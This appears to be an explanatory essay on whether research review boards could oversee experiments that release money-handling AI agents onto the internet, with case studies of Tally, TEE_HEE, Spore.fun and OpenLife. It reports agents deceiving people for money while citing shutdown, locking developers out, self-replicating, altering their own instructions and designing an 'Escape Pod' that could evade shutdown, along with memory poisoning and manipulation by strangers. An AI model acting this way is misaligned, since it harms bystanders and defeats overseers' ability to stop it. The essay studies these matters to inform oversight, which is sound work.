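# Review boards for experiments that release AI agents able to earn and spend money

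## What is a release experiment, and what do research review boards do?

A release experiment is a study or trial in which AI agents act on the open internet among people who did not agree to take part. Researchers, companies and hobbyists have run such experiments since at least 2024, often with agents that hold and spend money, and no ethics board has clear responsibility for them. In the United States, committees do review much of the research on human subjects, laboratory animals and engineered genetic material before it begins, and proposals for reviewing AI experiments often take those committees as a starting point.

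The website Running Unattended documents a small example, a business run by an AI agent named Tally. An unnamed person opened the accounts, gave the agent a $100 prepaid card, and set it a goal of bringing in $10,000 within 60 days. Tally posts on X and Bluesky, sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and works in a few scheduled sessions a day. Its only memory between sessions is a set of plain text files written in earlier sessions. By the evening of the second day, it had 24 visitors, two followers on Bluesky and no revenue.

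### The basic terms

An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and to act through tools such as web browsers, email and payments. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, also require an agent to have memory that persists between sessions and to be able to act without a prompt. Tally meets this definition if a scheduled wake-up counts as acting without a prompt. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and pays for or configures it.

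A trial counts as a release experiment because of where the agent acts and whom it meets, whether or not the operator is a scientist. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent economies by permeability, the extent to which events inside the economy and events outside it can affect each other. A release experiment is deliberately permeable, unlike a simulated market where agents trade play money, which is nearly impermeable. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that agents bombarded the news site Futurism with pleas for $20, warned that they would face shutdown without the money, and sometimes posed as children. The recipients were bystanders, meaning people affected by an experiment they never enrolled in.

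Economic capacity is an agent's ability to hold, earn and spend money, issue tokens or hire people. Tally has a card and an online checkout. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, a platform where each new agent launched its own cryptocurrency token. The starting budget is a poor guide to the danger. Tally's $100 limits what its operator put at stake, but not third-party exposure, the most that people outside the experiment could lose through the agents' actions. An agent with almost no money can still take payments from strangers or talk them into a bad purchase.

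Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or offspring that alters how it later behaves. Tally's text files are a mild case. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported a stranger case in which an agent changed the language model it ran on.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These experiments use one to take control away from the operator in a way that outsiders can check. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how this worked for TEE_HEE, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The developers gave the program the login for an email account. The program, running inside the sealed area, changed the email password, logged in to X, changed the password there too, and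 removed the linked phone number, connected apps and open sessions so that the developers could not get back in. It also generated the wallet's key inside the sealed area. The hardware then produced a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software, which anyone can compare with the published code.

The seal had limits. The language model ran elsewhere, through a commercial service that the developers had to trust. The program released the account credentials to its human administrator after seven days, and the developers could have unplugged the one machine that ran the program at any time during that week.

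The copies or parts of a distributed system run on machines that different parties control, so no single party runs the whole system or can switch it off. Hu and Rong describe markets in which data centres and people at home rent out spare computing power for cryptocurrency, with no central company approving who rents it. An agent could move among these hosts as prices or availability changed. Sealing an agent makes it hard to inspect, but the machine's owner can still switch it off. If an agent is instead spread across fifty ordinary computers, their owners can inspect it, but none of them can stop it alone. An agent that was both sealed and spread out would be hard to inspect and hard to stop.

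### How independent can an agent become?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the most precise account of where this could lead. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks, including running programs and using online services, without real-time human oversight.
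- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

The last property concerns only how an agent pursues its goal. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the top-level goal their developer gave them, such as making money or surviving. They regard agents that evolve their own goals as a different and poorly understood problem.

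They use these properties to define four levels. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can easily end it by stopping the process or revoking the credentials. Such agents are common. Tally is at Level 1 even though it has a card, because a person provided the money and Tally has not earned any yet.

Level 2 begins when an agent controls its own funds and breaks even. The condition is

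E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and the right-hand side is what it costs to run over the same period: calls to the language model, outside tools, rented computers, payment fees and the waste from failed attempts. On paper this does not look far off. Qu and colleagues cite a model with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which is nearly $29 a day. But one good week is weak evidence of a living, and the two figures come from different systems.

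Agents have done worse in longer trials. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial-life project that ran for about twelve weeks, in which none of the six agents earned enough to outlast its starting balance. In December 2026, Koebler found agents from iLands pitching articles about how nobody wanted to give them money (*Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, 2026). The best example of Level 2 is Spore.fun, whose agents funded their own computing, although the money came from speculators buying their tokens. Qu and colleagues consider that kind of income fragile because a platform can end it by changing its policy. Agents seem to have reached Level 2 for limited periods, but none of these examples shows one staying there by selling useful work.

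Even a rich Level 2 agent depends on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can switch it off. At Level 3 the agent escapes this by renting new machines, transferring its keys, instructions and memory to them, and resuming there without human help. What persists is then a lineage of copies. The condition for survival is a race:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

A lineage of agents grows only if new working copies appear faster than hosts, platforms or authorities remove them. If they remove ten a day, more than ten new copies must launch successfully each day.

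The evidence for Level 3 is partial. Spore.fun's agents reproduced over several generations, but they followed a fixed script, and only the original agent was still alive when Hu and Rong wrote. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests by the AI company Anthropic, with some security steps removed. Anthropic also thinks that small models may be months away from copying themselves on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). These results bear on the left side of the inequality. The right side depends on how quickly hosts notice and react, which a simplified test cannot measure, so a lineage that outruns attempts to remove it is still a projection.

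Level 4 is also a projection. An agent at this level would cover its own costs, replicate, and keep revising its own strategies, tools and code. It would propose a change, test it, deploy it, watch the results and undo it if performance fell. Its developer could launch it and have no further involvement. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, partly because agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work. In CBS News' *AI agents could soon work, earn money and operate without a boss*, published in December, co-author Dawn Song still described self-replicating agents that earn money without oversight as something that could come soon.

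The levels are of limited use for deciding what to review, because real agents do not acquire the properties in this order. OpenLife's agents received an allowance from the researchers, which put them at Level 1 by income, but they also rewrote the files that shaped their later behaviour, which is some of the self-modification expected only at Level 4. The iLands agents failed to make money but still reached bystanders. A reviewer would learn more by asking about each property separately.

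### The three existing boards

The existing committees arose from different scandals and fears. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 11,913 institutional review boards, 1,152 animal care committees in the United States and 1,362 biosafety committees in September 2019.

The institutional review board (IRB) exists because researchers abused the people they studied. After the crimes of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent essential and required the scientist in charge to halt any experiment likely to injure or kill a subject. That duty is an early form of stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which an experiment must pause or end. In the United States, the decisive scandal was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers followed syphilis in poor Black men for 40 years without treating them. Jordan recounts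 that the study had no outside evaluation, no safeguards for its subjects and no compensation. The Belmont Report, written by a national commission in the years after the study was exposed, set out three principles: respect for persons, which underlies informed consent; beneficence, the duty to limit harm and increase benefit; and justice, the fair sharing of research's burdens and rewards. The report had no legal force, but in 1991 the Common Rule gave 18 federal agencies and departments enforceable procedures for the research they sponsored. An IRB protects the people under study by reviewing the research before the researcher approaches them. The researcher submits a protocol covering the purpose, methods, consent process and handling of data, and the board reviews riskier studies in more depth.

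Public anger over the treatment of animals led to the institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC). People had long opposed vivisection, and in 1966 *Life* magazine published an article comparing animal research facilities to concentration camps. People also worried that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act that year, and later amendments and agency policies created the present committees. Because animals cannot consent, the researcher must justify their use to the committee before the work starts. The justification is guided by the three Rs: replace animals with another method where possible, reduce their number to the minimum that will answer the question, and refine procedures and housing to minimize suffering. Once the work begins, the committee continues to oversee the animals' housing, pain relief and death.

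The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) dates back to the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms and some of them worried that they might create something harmful they could not control. They called for a voluntary moratorium in 1974. At the Asilomar meeting in California in 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the risk, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that approach into its Guidelines. The IBC protects laboratory workers, the public and the environment, so unlike the other two boards, it deals mainly with harm that escapes the experiment.

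An experiment's hazard determines when a biosafety committee acts. Under the Guidelines that Jordan describes, researchers need approval from both the local committee and the NIH director before making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control the disease it causes. For some genetic changes to rodents at the lowest containment level, researchers only have to notify the committee when they begin the work. Buying rodents that already carry such changes is generally exempt. Jordan considers this kind of committee the best model for reviewing AI research, largely because it was designed for uncertain science and sorts experiments by risk.

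### What the boards take for granted

For all their differences, these boards rely on three assumptions that a panel for release experiments, whatever its legal form, could not count on.

Research review boards assume that an identifiable institution is responsible for the research. A university or hospital that conducts federally supported research on people gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. Institutions that use animals file a separate assurance, and biosafety committees register with the NIH. Officials can inspect the institution, and the institution can discipline the researcher. Some release experiments come from universities and companies, but Tally's operator needed only a prepaid card and some accounts.

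Research review boards assume a fixed protocol. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's statement of research ethics, forbids any amendment to a protocol until the review committee has approved it. This works when changes are fairly rare and the researcher makes them. Masumori and colleagues deliberately left OpenLife's design open and added tools and processes during the run, often because the agents had asked for them. They defend this as part of the method, since freezing the system would have removed what they wanted to study. An agent that edits its own instructions can change the experiment itself, even while its operator is asleep.

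The boards also assume that an experiment has a clear boundary. An animal facility has walls, and a biosafety laboratory has a containment level. A survey or clinical trial may spread over many places, but its researchers can usually say who is in it. A release experiment deliberately lacks such a boundary, and its operator may be unable to add one later. Tomašev and colleagues point out that how far an agent economy mixes with the human one depends on the choices of many actors, none of whom controls it alone.

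## What have agents with their own money done once released?

Truth Terminal, an early and famous case, began as performance art. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created the agent, which posted absurd and provocative material on X. According to Hu and Rong, it asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and its companion token, GOAT, reached a total value of about $1 billion in December 2024. GOAT was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends on attention and jokes rather than on any business. Truth Terminal showed that an agent with an audience could draw a great deal of money from strangers. Two later projects, Spore.fun and OpenLife, were experiments with agents that had to cover their own costs, and researchers described both in enough detail to examine what a reviewer would have caught.

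### Spore.fun

The Spore.fun project addressed a problem in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems in software and other media. Digital organisms in closed simulated worlds evolve new behaviors for a while and then stop. Some researchers suspect that evolution keeps producing novelty only in systems that exchange energy or information with their surroundings. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out trusted execution environments, used the cryptocurrency market as the surroundings for their agents. They launched the project on 25 December 2024, and the first agent issued its token the next day.

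Hu and Rong describe the life cycle, and a writer under the name 0xjs adds how the agents divided up their tokens:

1. A new agent starts up inside a TEE with a file of settings that serves as its genome. It opens an X account and issues a token through Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create one on the Solana blockchain.
2. It buys 10.1% of its own tokens and keeps 10%. It pays rent for the TEE out of its treasury and posts on X to attract buyers.
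3. If the market value of all its tokens reaches $500,000, it may reproduce. It copies its genome, randomly changes some settings, such as how often the agent posts, and launches a child with its own wallet and token. The child hands 5% of its tokens to the parent.
4. If it misses the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules require it to destroy itself. Any money left over goes into a shared treasury.

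Price was the only measure of fitness. At the threshold, an agent's own 10% was worth $50,000 on paper, so every agent on the platform was promoting an asset it held. Hu and Rong collected the original agent's output from January to April 2025 and counted 946 original posts and 16,268 replies to other accounts, a total of more than 140 a day.

The system worked as designed, and the original agent had thirteen descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 it had outlived them all. It had $114,072 in its wallet, and its tokens had a total value of $1.1 million.

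People who had bought those tokens early in the new year had already lost nearly everything. The price peaked at about eight cents on 1 January 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, making the whole supply of one billion tokens worth about $81 million. By late November 2026 the supply was worth about $62,000, down 99.92%, and some 18,500 people still held tokens. Solana Compass, a site that tracks Solana tokens, lists the agent as silent on X since January 2026. Nobody seems to have worked out how much Spore.fun's buyers lost in total. Hu and Rong mention significant gains for some people but only infer losses for others.

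Most of the trouble came from other people's trading bots, known as snipers. Pump.fun raises a new token's price as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay the least. Blockchain wallets are public, and the snipers watched the wallets that paid for each child's launch. They bought up the cheap early supply in the same block, or batch of transactions, in which the token first appeared. That left little for ordinary buyers and little money for the new agent. Hu and Rong write that the snipers wiped out generation 1, but in their own family tree generation 1 is the agent that was still alive in May. They probably mean the first attempts to launch children.

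The developers responded with two patches. For the second generation, they spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one least affected by snipers. Legitimate buyers complained that this was a "pre-announced rug", a reference to the rug pull, a scam in which a token's creators disappear with the buyers' money. For the third generation, the agent launched candidates in several random phases, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural. All of this happened in less than three months. The first patch deserves more attention than Hu and Rong give it, because it protected the agents partly at the expense of the people buying from them.

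The agents' memory was another weak point. Each agent stored every mention, reply and quotation it received on X, and the stored text influenced what it wrote later. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it. The result was embarrassment, but trolls could presumably have used the same method to make an agent post false claims about a token to followers who were also buying it.

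Hu and Rong regard a disagreement between Adam and Eve, the two second-generation agents, as the most revealing surprise, because the two had identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their children, Adam posted a message rejecting any "human-interaction features" in its bloodline, while Eve supported the idea. Tong based the policy for each agent's line on its response. Adam's line would launch on Pump.fun with no protection against snipers, in the hope that a few agents would succeed spectacularly even though many would die. Eve's line would accept proposals from people, cap individual contributions, and set aside fixed shares of the treasury for running costs and for the parent.

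Hu and Rong interpret this as cultural speciation, in which identical agents diverge because they have different memories. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from only two agents answering one question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies with the same memory can also give different answers. After the agents answered differently, a person wrote the rules that made the difference permanent.

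The whole Spore.fun project depended on people. Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, promised agents "completely free from human intervention", and Phala has advertised the project in similar terms. But the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice, set the conditions for each line of agents to survive, and kept a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong ask whether such agents evolve in the wild or in a curated terrarium. For a reviewer, the interventions are partly good news because identifiable people could act when something went wrong, but they undermine the claim that the agents ran without human direction.

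All of this surprised the project's creators, according to Hu and Rong. It would not all have surprised an informed outsider. A reviewer who read the plans in December 2024 could have foreseen:

- Losses among token buyers. Tong's essay, published the day before launch, warned readers not to invest money lightly and called the platform a brutal arena.
- Sniping. Hu and Rong themselves cite a 2023 study by Cernera and colleagues of sniper bots on two other blockchains. The engineering company Nethermind describes the same attack on other launches of agent tokens, so nothing about Spore.fun was peculiar in this respect.
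- Poisoned memory. The design let any stranger write to the agent's memory by replying to it, and a reviewer had only to ask what would happen if many strangers did so on purpose.
- Dependence on X. The platform's posting limits and its power to suspend automated accounts were public, although it tightened its policy on inauthentic accounts in April 2025.

Some things became apparent only during the run. One developer recalled that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the contracts went live. A patch written after the experiment began caused the complaints about the seven-way launch, so no prior review could have covered it. Nor could anyone have guessed that two posts by agents would lead the founder to set up two different economic systems.

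### OpenLife

OpenLife had no token, which removed the largest source of loss. Masumori and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could sustain itself in the real world if its survival depended on its actions. They ran six agents, named sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents had no assigned task. Each call to a language model cost money, and an agent with an empty balance counted as dead. People created the accounts and gave technical help, but otherwise left the agents to decide what to do each day.

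The first crisis was the cost of waking the agent sami. The platform woke it every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time. Most of the daily budget went on wake-ups after which sami went back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose its name and rewrote the file that describes who it is, opening with a greeting to the version of itself that would wake next. The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves.

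The agents had a fixed starting balance of $600 and were supposed to run until it was gone. Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to outlast it to their weakness at finding useful work for themselves, and also to websites that require phone numbers and proof that the user is human. On 9 May 2026 they began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first earned income came about five weeks later. Sami had collected twenty of its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and a stranger bought a copy for $5, equal to eight hours of the basic income. Sami noticed the sale about a day later.

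Under the original rule, every agent that failed to earn would stop by itself, and it was always clear how long the experiment had left. This worked as a stopping rule, whether or not the researchers thought of it as one. Once they began paying the agents a daily allowance, the experiment could run for as long as they chose to fund it. If a panel had approved six agents with $600, the study would no longer have matched that approval by the middle of May.

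The researchers also changed the agents' instructions partway through the run. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default prompt presents the agent as a personal assistant without goals of its own and includes the clause "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers deleted that clause. They also told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled the transcripts so that an agent would read its own past words as those of a self rather than an assistant.

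Masumori and colleagues wanted the agents to take more initiative, and they seem to have succeeded. They counted a message on Discord, the chat service the agents shared, as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages were rare before the change and rose steeply after it. The researchers altered several things at around the same time, so they say they cannot separate emergent behaviour from behaviour that the new framing suggested. The agents could also find out that they were in an artificial-life experiment, and several discussed it.

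The agents' contact with the public was mostly harmless but sometimes unwelcome. All six posted on X, and people dismissed one bout of mass posting as "slop". Strangers could also influence what the agents did. Sami built a small game largely because someone on a forum had asked for one. More seriously, liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a password-like string that lets a program use an online service, and ran a command with it before checking whether the sender was legitimate. This caused no serious harm, but if the key had been stolen, a bystander would have faced a bill or a security breach, and the researchers' precautions were aimed mainly at the agents. Afterward, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact, and when one of them exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, it warned the others.

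The agents then worried about how to tell a real autonomous agent from a person posing as one, so they set up a system in which established agents vouch for one another by signing a fingerprint of each other's memory. They also designed what they called the Escape Pod protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere if the group agrees that the agent's host machine has died. Masumori and colleagues present this as mutual aid and report no attempt to bypass containment. But a machine that the researchers have switched off is also dead, and on the description given, nothing obvious would stop the agents from treating a deliberate shutdown as an accident to recover from.

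Masumori and colleagues defend removing the self-preservation clause by saying the experiment was contained, since people metered the agents' resources, monitored their behaviour and could halt any of them. These are real safeguards, and Spore.fun's buyers would have benefited from as much attention. The paper mentions no ethics review, though one may have taken place, and four of the five authors list an affiliation with the University of Tokyo, so they had ties to at least one large research institution. The account of the safeguards comes entirely from the people who ran the experiment. Twelve quiet weeks with six closely watched agents also provide little evidence about rarer failures.

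A reviewer could have foreseen a good deal here:

- The agents would probably run out of money. The useful question was what the researchers would do then, and an answer given in advance would have settled whether the $600 was a limit or only a first instalment.
- Strangers would try to manipulate agents that read email and forums. A rule against using credentials from unknown senders would have covered liv's mistake.
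- Pressure to survive could produce bad behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami had published a simulation in 2025 in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their task, and even attacked competitors. Removing an instruction against self-preservation was the sort of step that called for a second opinion.

The vouching system, the Escape Pod and the book emerged only during the run. The researchers chose to delete the clause, but they did so about a month after the start, so reviewers who finished at launch would have seen the agents with the clause still in place.

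### Could a rehearsal have found the problems?

Some developers of self-sustaining software have tested it away from the public first. OpenLife grew out of an earlier project by members of its team, an Ethereum program that copied itself and earned the money it needed to keep running. According to *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), the team ran the program in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no value, before any release on the main network. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes servers that rent more servers with bitcoin. Their developers ran the unmodified code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market before going fully live.

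A rehearsal of this kind would have revealed OpenLife's expensive wake-ups on the first night. It would have revealed Spore.fun's snipers only if someone had thought to include snipers in the replica, and it could not have shown how real speculators would react to Adam and Eve. The artificial-life researchers would add that a closed rehearsal removes what they want to study, which is true for their main question. A rehearsal is still worth running for the parts of the system that do not depend on strangers, such as wallets, budgets and kill switches.

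### How autonomous were these agents?

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of autonomy in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than on fixed rules. A program has execution autonomy if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. Accounts of such projects tend to treat a wallet as what sets an agent free, which Allen and colleagues argue confuses the two. A simple program on a blockchain can have a great deal of execution autonomy and no intelligence at all. Most current agents make their own decisions but run on servers that an administrator can turn off.

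A wallet provides neither kind. It lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Agents can also do this without a blockchain, by using ordinary payment systems through software.

OpenLife's agents had considerable intelligence autonomy but almost no execution autonomy, because people controlled their money and could halt them. Spore.fun's agents had somewhat more execution autonomy because the TEE protected their code and keys from tampering, but the developers' kill switch and X's control over accounts limited it. In each case the behaviour that worried people came from intelligence autonomy, and people could end it because execution autonomy was weak. The Escape Pod would have given OpenLife's agents some execution autonomy as well.

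Harm to outsiders requires neither. Spore.fun's buyers could lose money whether an agent, a developer or a ten-line script was posting the price announcements.

### The agent-token market

The best evidence comes from a market-wide study, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026). The researchers began with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI, classed 1,035 as trading or investment agents, and chose 10 of these to study closely, favouring large projects and a range of types. Their affiliations include IC3 and Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the field.

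Only three of the ten projects traded with pooled money. Two put funds into passive strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Even where an agent's wallet was public, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the agent or a person had started a given trade, because a blockchain doesn't record who decided to make it. They also interviewed the teams behind two leading platforms. The ElizaOS team, whose framework Spore.fun used, said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team described few of the more than 17,000 agents launched on its platform by September 2025 as advanced. The ten projects are not a representative sample, and the interviews and trading records predate the much stronger models of 2026, so agents may well trade on their own more often now. But there was little sign of autonomous trading behind the tokens in the period when buyers lost the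 most.

To measure what buyers gained or lost, Yu and colleagues analysed 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana. They treated a rise in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's median price and a fall as a sale, and they matched each sale to the oldest tokens still in the wallet. The result for each wallet is

total = (sale price − purchase price of the tokens sold) + (current value − purchase cost of the tokens kept)

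Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2, and the price drops to 50 cents. The sale made a $100 profit, counting the $1 tokens as the ones sold. The remaining tokens cost $300 and are now worth $50, a loss of $250. Overall, the person has lost $150.

By the end of February 2026, the wallets were down a combined $191.7 million, after paper gains that once exceeded $2.4 billion. The projects' treasuries were still up $34.3 million. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peaks, while Solana's own currency fell 54% from peak to trough over the main study period.

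The table breaks the combined figure down by project. Where Yu and colleagues report only the average per wallet, the net result is that average multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Median result | Wallets with a loss | Net result for holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 66.6% | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 53.8% | +$24.1 million |
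| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 65.8% | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 78.1% | about −$166 million |
| Seven smaller projects | 81,642 | −$21.05 to $0 | 37% to 84% | about −$54 million |

One project with about 1% of the wallets accounts for most of the net loss. The typical holder lost a few dollars or less. Truth Terminal's holders made a profit as a group, but more than half of them lost money.

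The net loss of $0.19 billion is also much smaller than the amount of money that changed hands. The top 1% of winning wallets gained $1.81 billion, which was 81.4% of all gains, so total gains were about $2.2 billion. The 575,246 losing wallets must therefore have lost about $2.4 billion, an average of around $4,200 each. The typical holder lost far less than that, so a small number of very large losses must account for most of the total.

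Some of those large losses may not be real. The method cannot distinguish buying tokens from receiving them in a transfer or giveaway, so a wallet that was given tokens at the peak appears to have paid the peak price for them. One person may also own many wallets. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt the broad pattern, in which a few people made a lot of money and most made nothing or lost a little.

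Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of payoffs to a pyramid scheme's, but stress that they are not accusing anyone of running one. Token prices had little to do with the funds the agents managed. The value of Axelrod's tokens peaked at $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of links between AI agents and blockchains, supports this reading and cites earlier work by Mafrur, which found that AI tokens were used mainly for speculation.

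A review rule limited to highly autonomous agents would have covered OpenLife, where reported losses to outsiders were small or zero, but missed most of the projects behind the $2.4 billion. Third-party exposure would be a better test, but it would also cover thousands of speculative tokens that were never experiments in any useful sense and that a research panel has no special competence to judge. Spore.fun was both an experiment and a speculative token project, since it was a real experiment that funded itself by selling a speculative asset to the public.

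Tokens are also no longer the main way agents reach strangers. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* gives the company's own count of 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, of which 5,210 had posted or otherwise acted on X. A panel that reviewed 20 of those 5,210 agents a week would need about five years to review them all. For releases of that size, it would have to review the platform and the limits the platform sets on every agent, rather than each agent individually.

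## Do existing review rules cover these experiments?

Existing review rules mostly do not cover these experiments. The closest fit is the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs institutional review boards. It applies to a study only if the study counts as research, involves human subjects as the regulation defines them, and has some link to the federal government. Many release experiments fail at least one of these tests. A board reviews those that pass, but its approval criteria concern harm to subjects, and most of the people an agent interacts with are not subjects.

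### What counts as human-subjects research

The wording matters here, because small phrases decide most cases. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a university deciding whether a study needs approval has to settle four things:

1. Whether the study is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that runs an agent only to see whether it makes money is probably not doing research. If the company designs the same run to teach the field something about agents, it probably is.
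2. Whether the study involves human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information, either by interacting or intervening with that person or by using private information that identifies them.
3. Whether a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates the research. An agency may fund a covered study only if the institution has promised in writing to follow the rules and, unless the study is exempt, has certified that a board approved it.
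4. Whether the study is exempt. The exemptions cover most surveys and interviews, observation of public behaviour, and the reuse of publicly available information. They also cover harmless, brief interventions with adults, but only if the adults agree beforehand.

The definition of a human subject excludes more of these experiments from review than any other part of the rules. When an agent emails a shop, a board could reasonably treat the email as the researcher's own, as it would an automated questionnaire. But the shopkeeper becomes a human subject only if the researcher then studies information about the shopkeeper. If the paper is about the agent's bank balance, plans and rewritten files, the shopkeeper is not a subject.

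This gap existed before AI agents. In one case, a professor of organizational behaviour wrote to 200 top restaurants in a city, falsely claiming that a diner had caught severe food poisoning there, to see how managers would respond. Daniel Nelson, a former head of human-research protection at the US Environmental Protection Agency, described the case at a workshop held by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) lists it among studies that would not ordinarily count as human-subjects research, because the professor was studying organizations. Chefs and waiters could still have lost their jobs over the invented complaint. An agent that sends misleading pitches to hundreds of businesses exposes their staff to much the same risk.

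Analysing people's private information can make them human subjects. Public replies on X are not private, but an email to an agent may be if the sender could reasonably expect it not to become public. A team that stores and analyses an agent's whole inbox may therefore have human subjects without intending to.

Newer guidance for AI studies keeps the same threshold. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), whose task force included staff from universities, drug companies, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, gives boards a list of seven questions. The second is whether the research involves human participants. If it does not, review is generally not required, and the board never reaches the fifth question, whether anyone has analysed the risks of the AI. That order suits the clinical research the framework addresses, where the people at risk are usually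 patients in the study, but it works badly for an agent whose risks fall on people outside the study.

### Two gaps in the approval criteria

If a release experiment does reach a board, the board must make the findings listed in Section 46.111 before approving it. The researchers must minimize risks to subjects, choose subjects fairly, seek consent or qualify for a waiver, and, where appropriate, monitor safety and protect privacy. Under paragraph (a)(2), the risks to subjects must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

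Under the same paragraph, a board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation's example is effects on public policy. So if a university team plans to publish a working method for agents to rent new servers and move themselves there, the board should not consider the possibility that criminals will use it two years later.

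The exclusion has a reasonable basis. Without it, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked where the findings might lead, and few boards are good at predicting how knowledge will be used. But the exclusion means that boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour without considering the harm people might do with it. For research on self-replicating agents, that harm may be among the main concerns.

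The rules have a separate gap for harm to bystanders during the experiment. Suppose the team's agent sells a worthless guide to 300 strangers while the study is running. The exclusion doesn't apply, because the buyers lose money through what the agent did, not because anyone applied the findings. But the criterion concerns "risks to subjects", and the buyers are not subjects. Adding "or others" to the criterion would help them, while deleting the sentence about long-range effects would not. The addition would still leave the published method for moving between servers outside the board's review.

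The regulation does require institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". A board may therefore hear about the 300 buyers after the sales, although no criterion required it to consider them before. But it can suspend approval only if the researchers break its requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. To be able to stop an agent for hurting bystanders, a board would have to write a limit on such harm into its conditions of approval.

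SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, acknowledges in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that the approval criteria do not mention people who are not subjects. It recommends that boards consider them anyway when the risk exceeds that of ordinary life, especially people who do not know they are exposed and cannot protect themselves. Someone who corresponds with an agent and believes it is a person fits that description. The committee points out that the US government compensated the infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee study, who were not subjects either.

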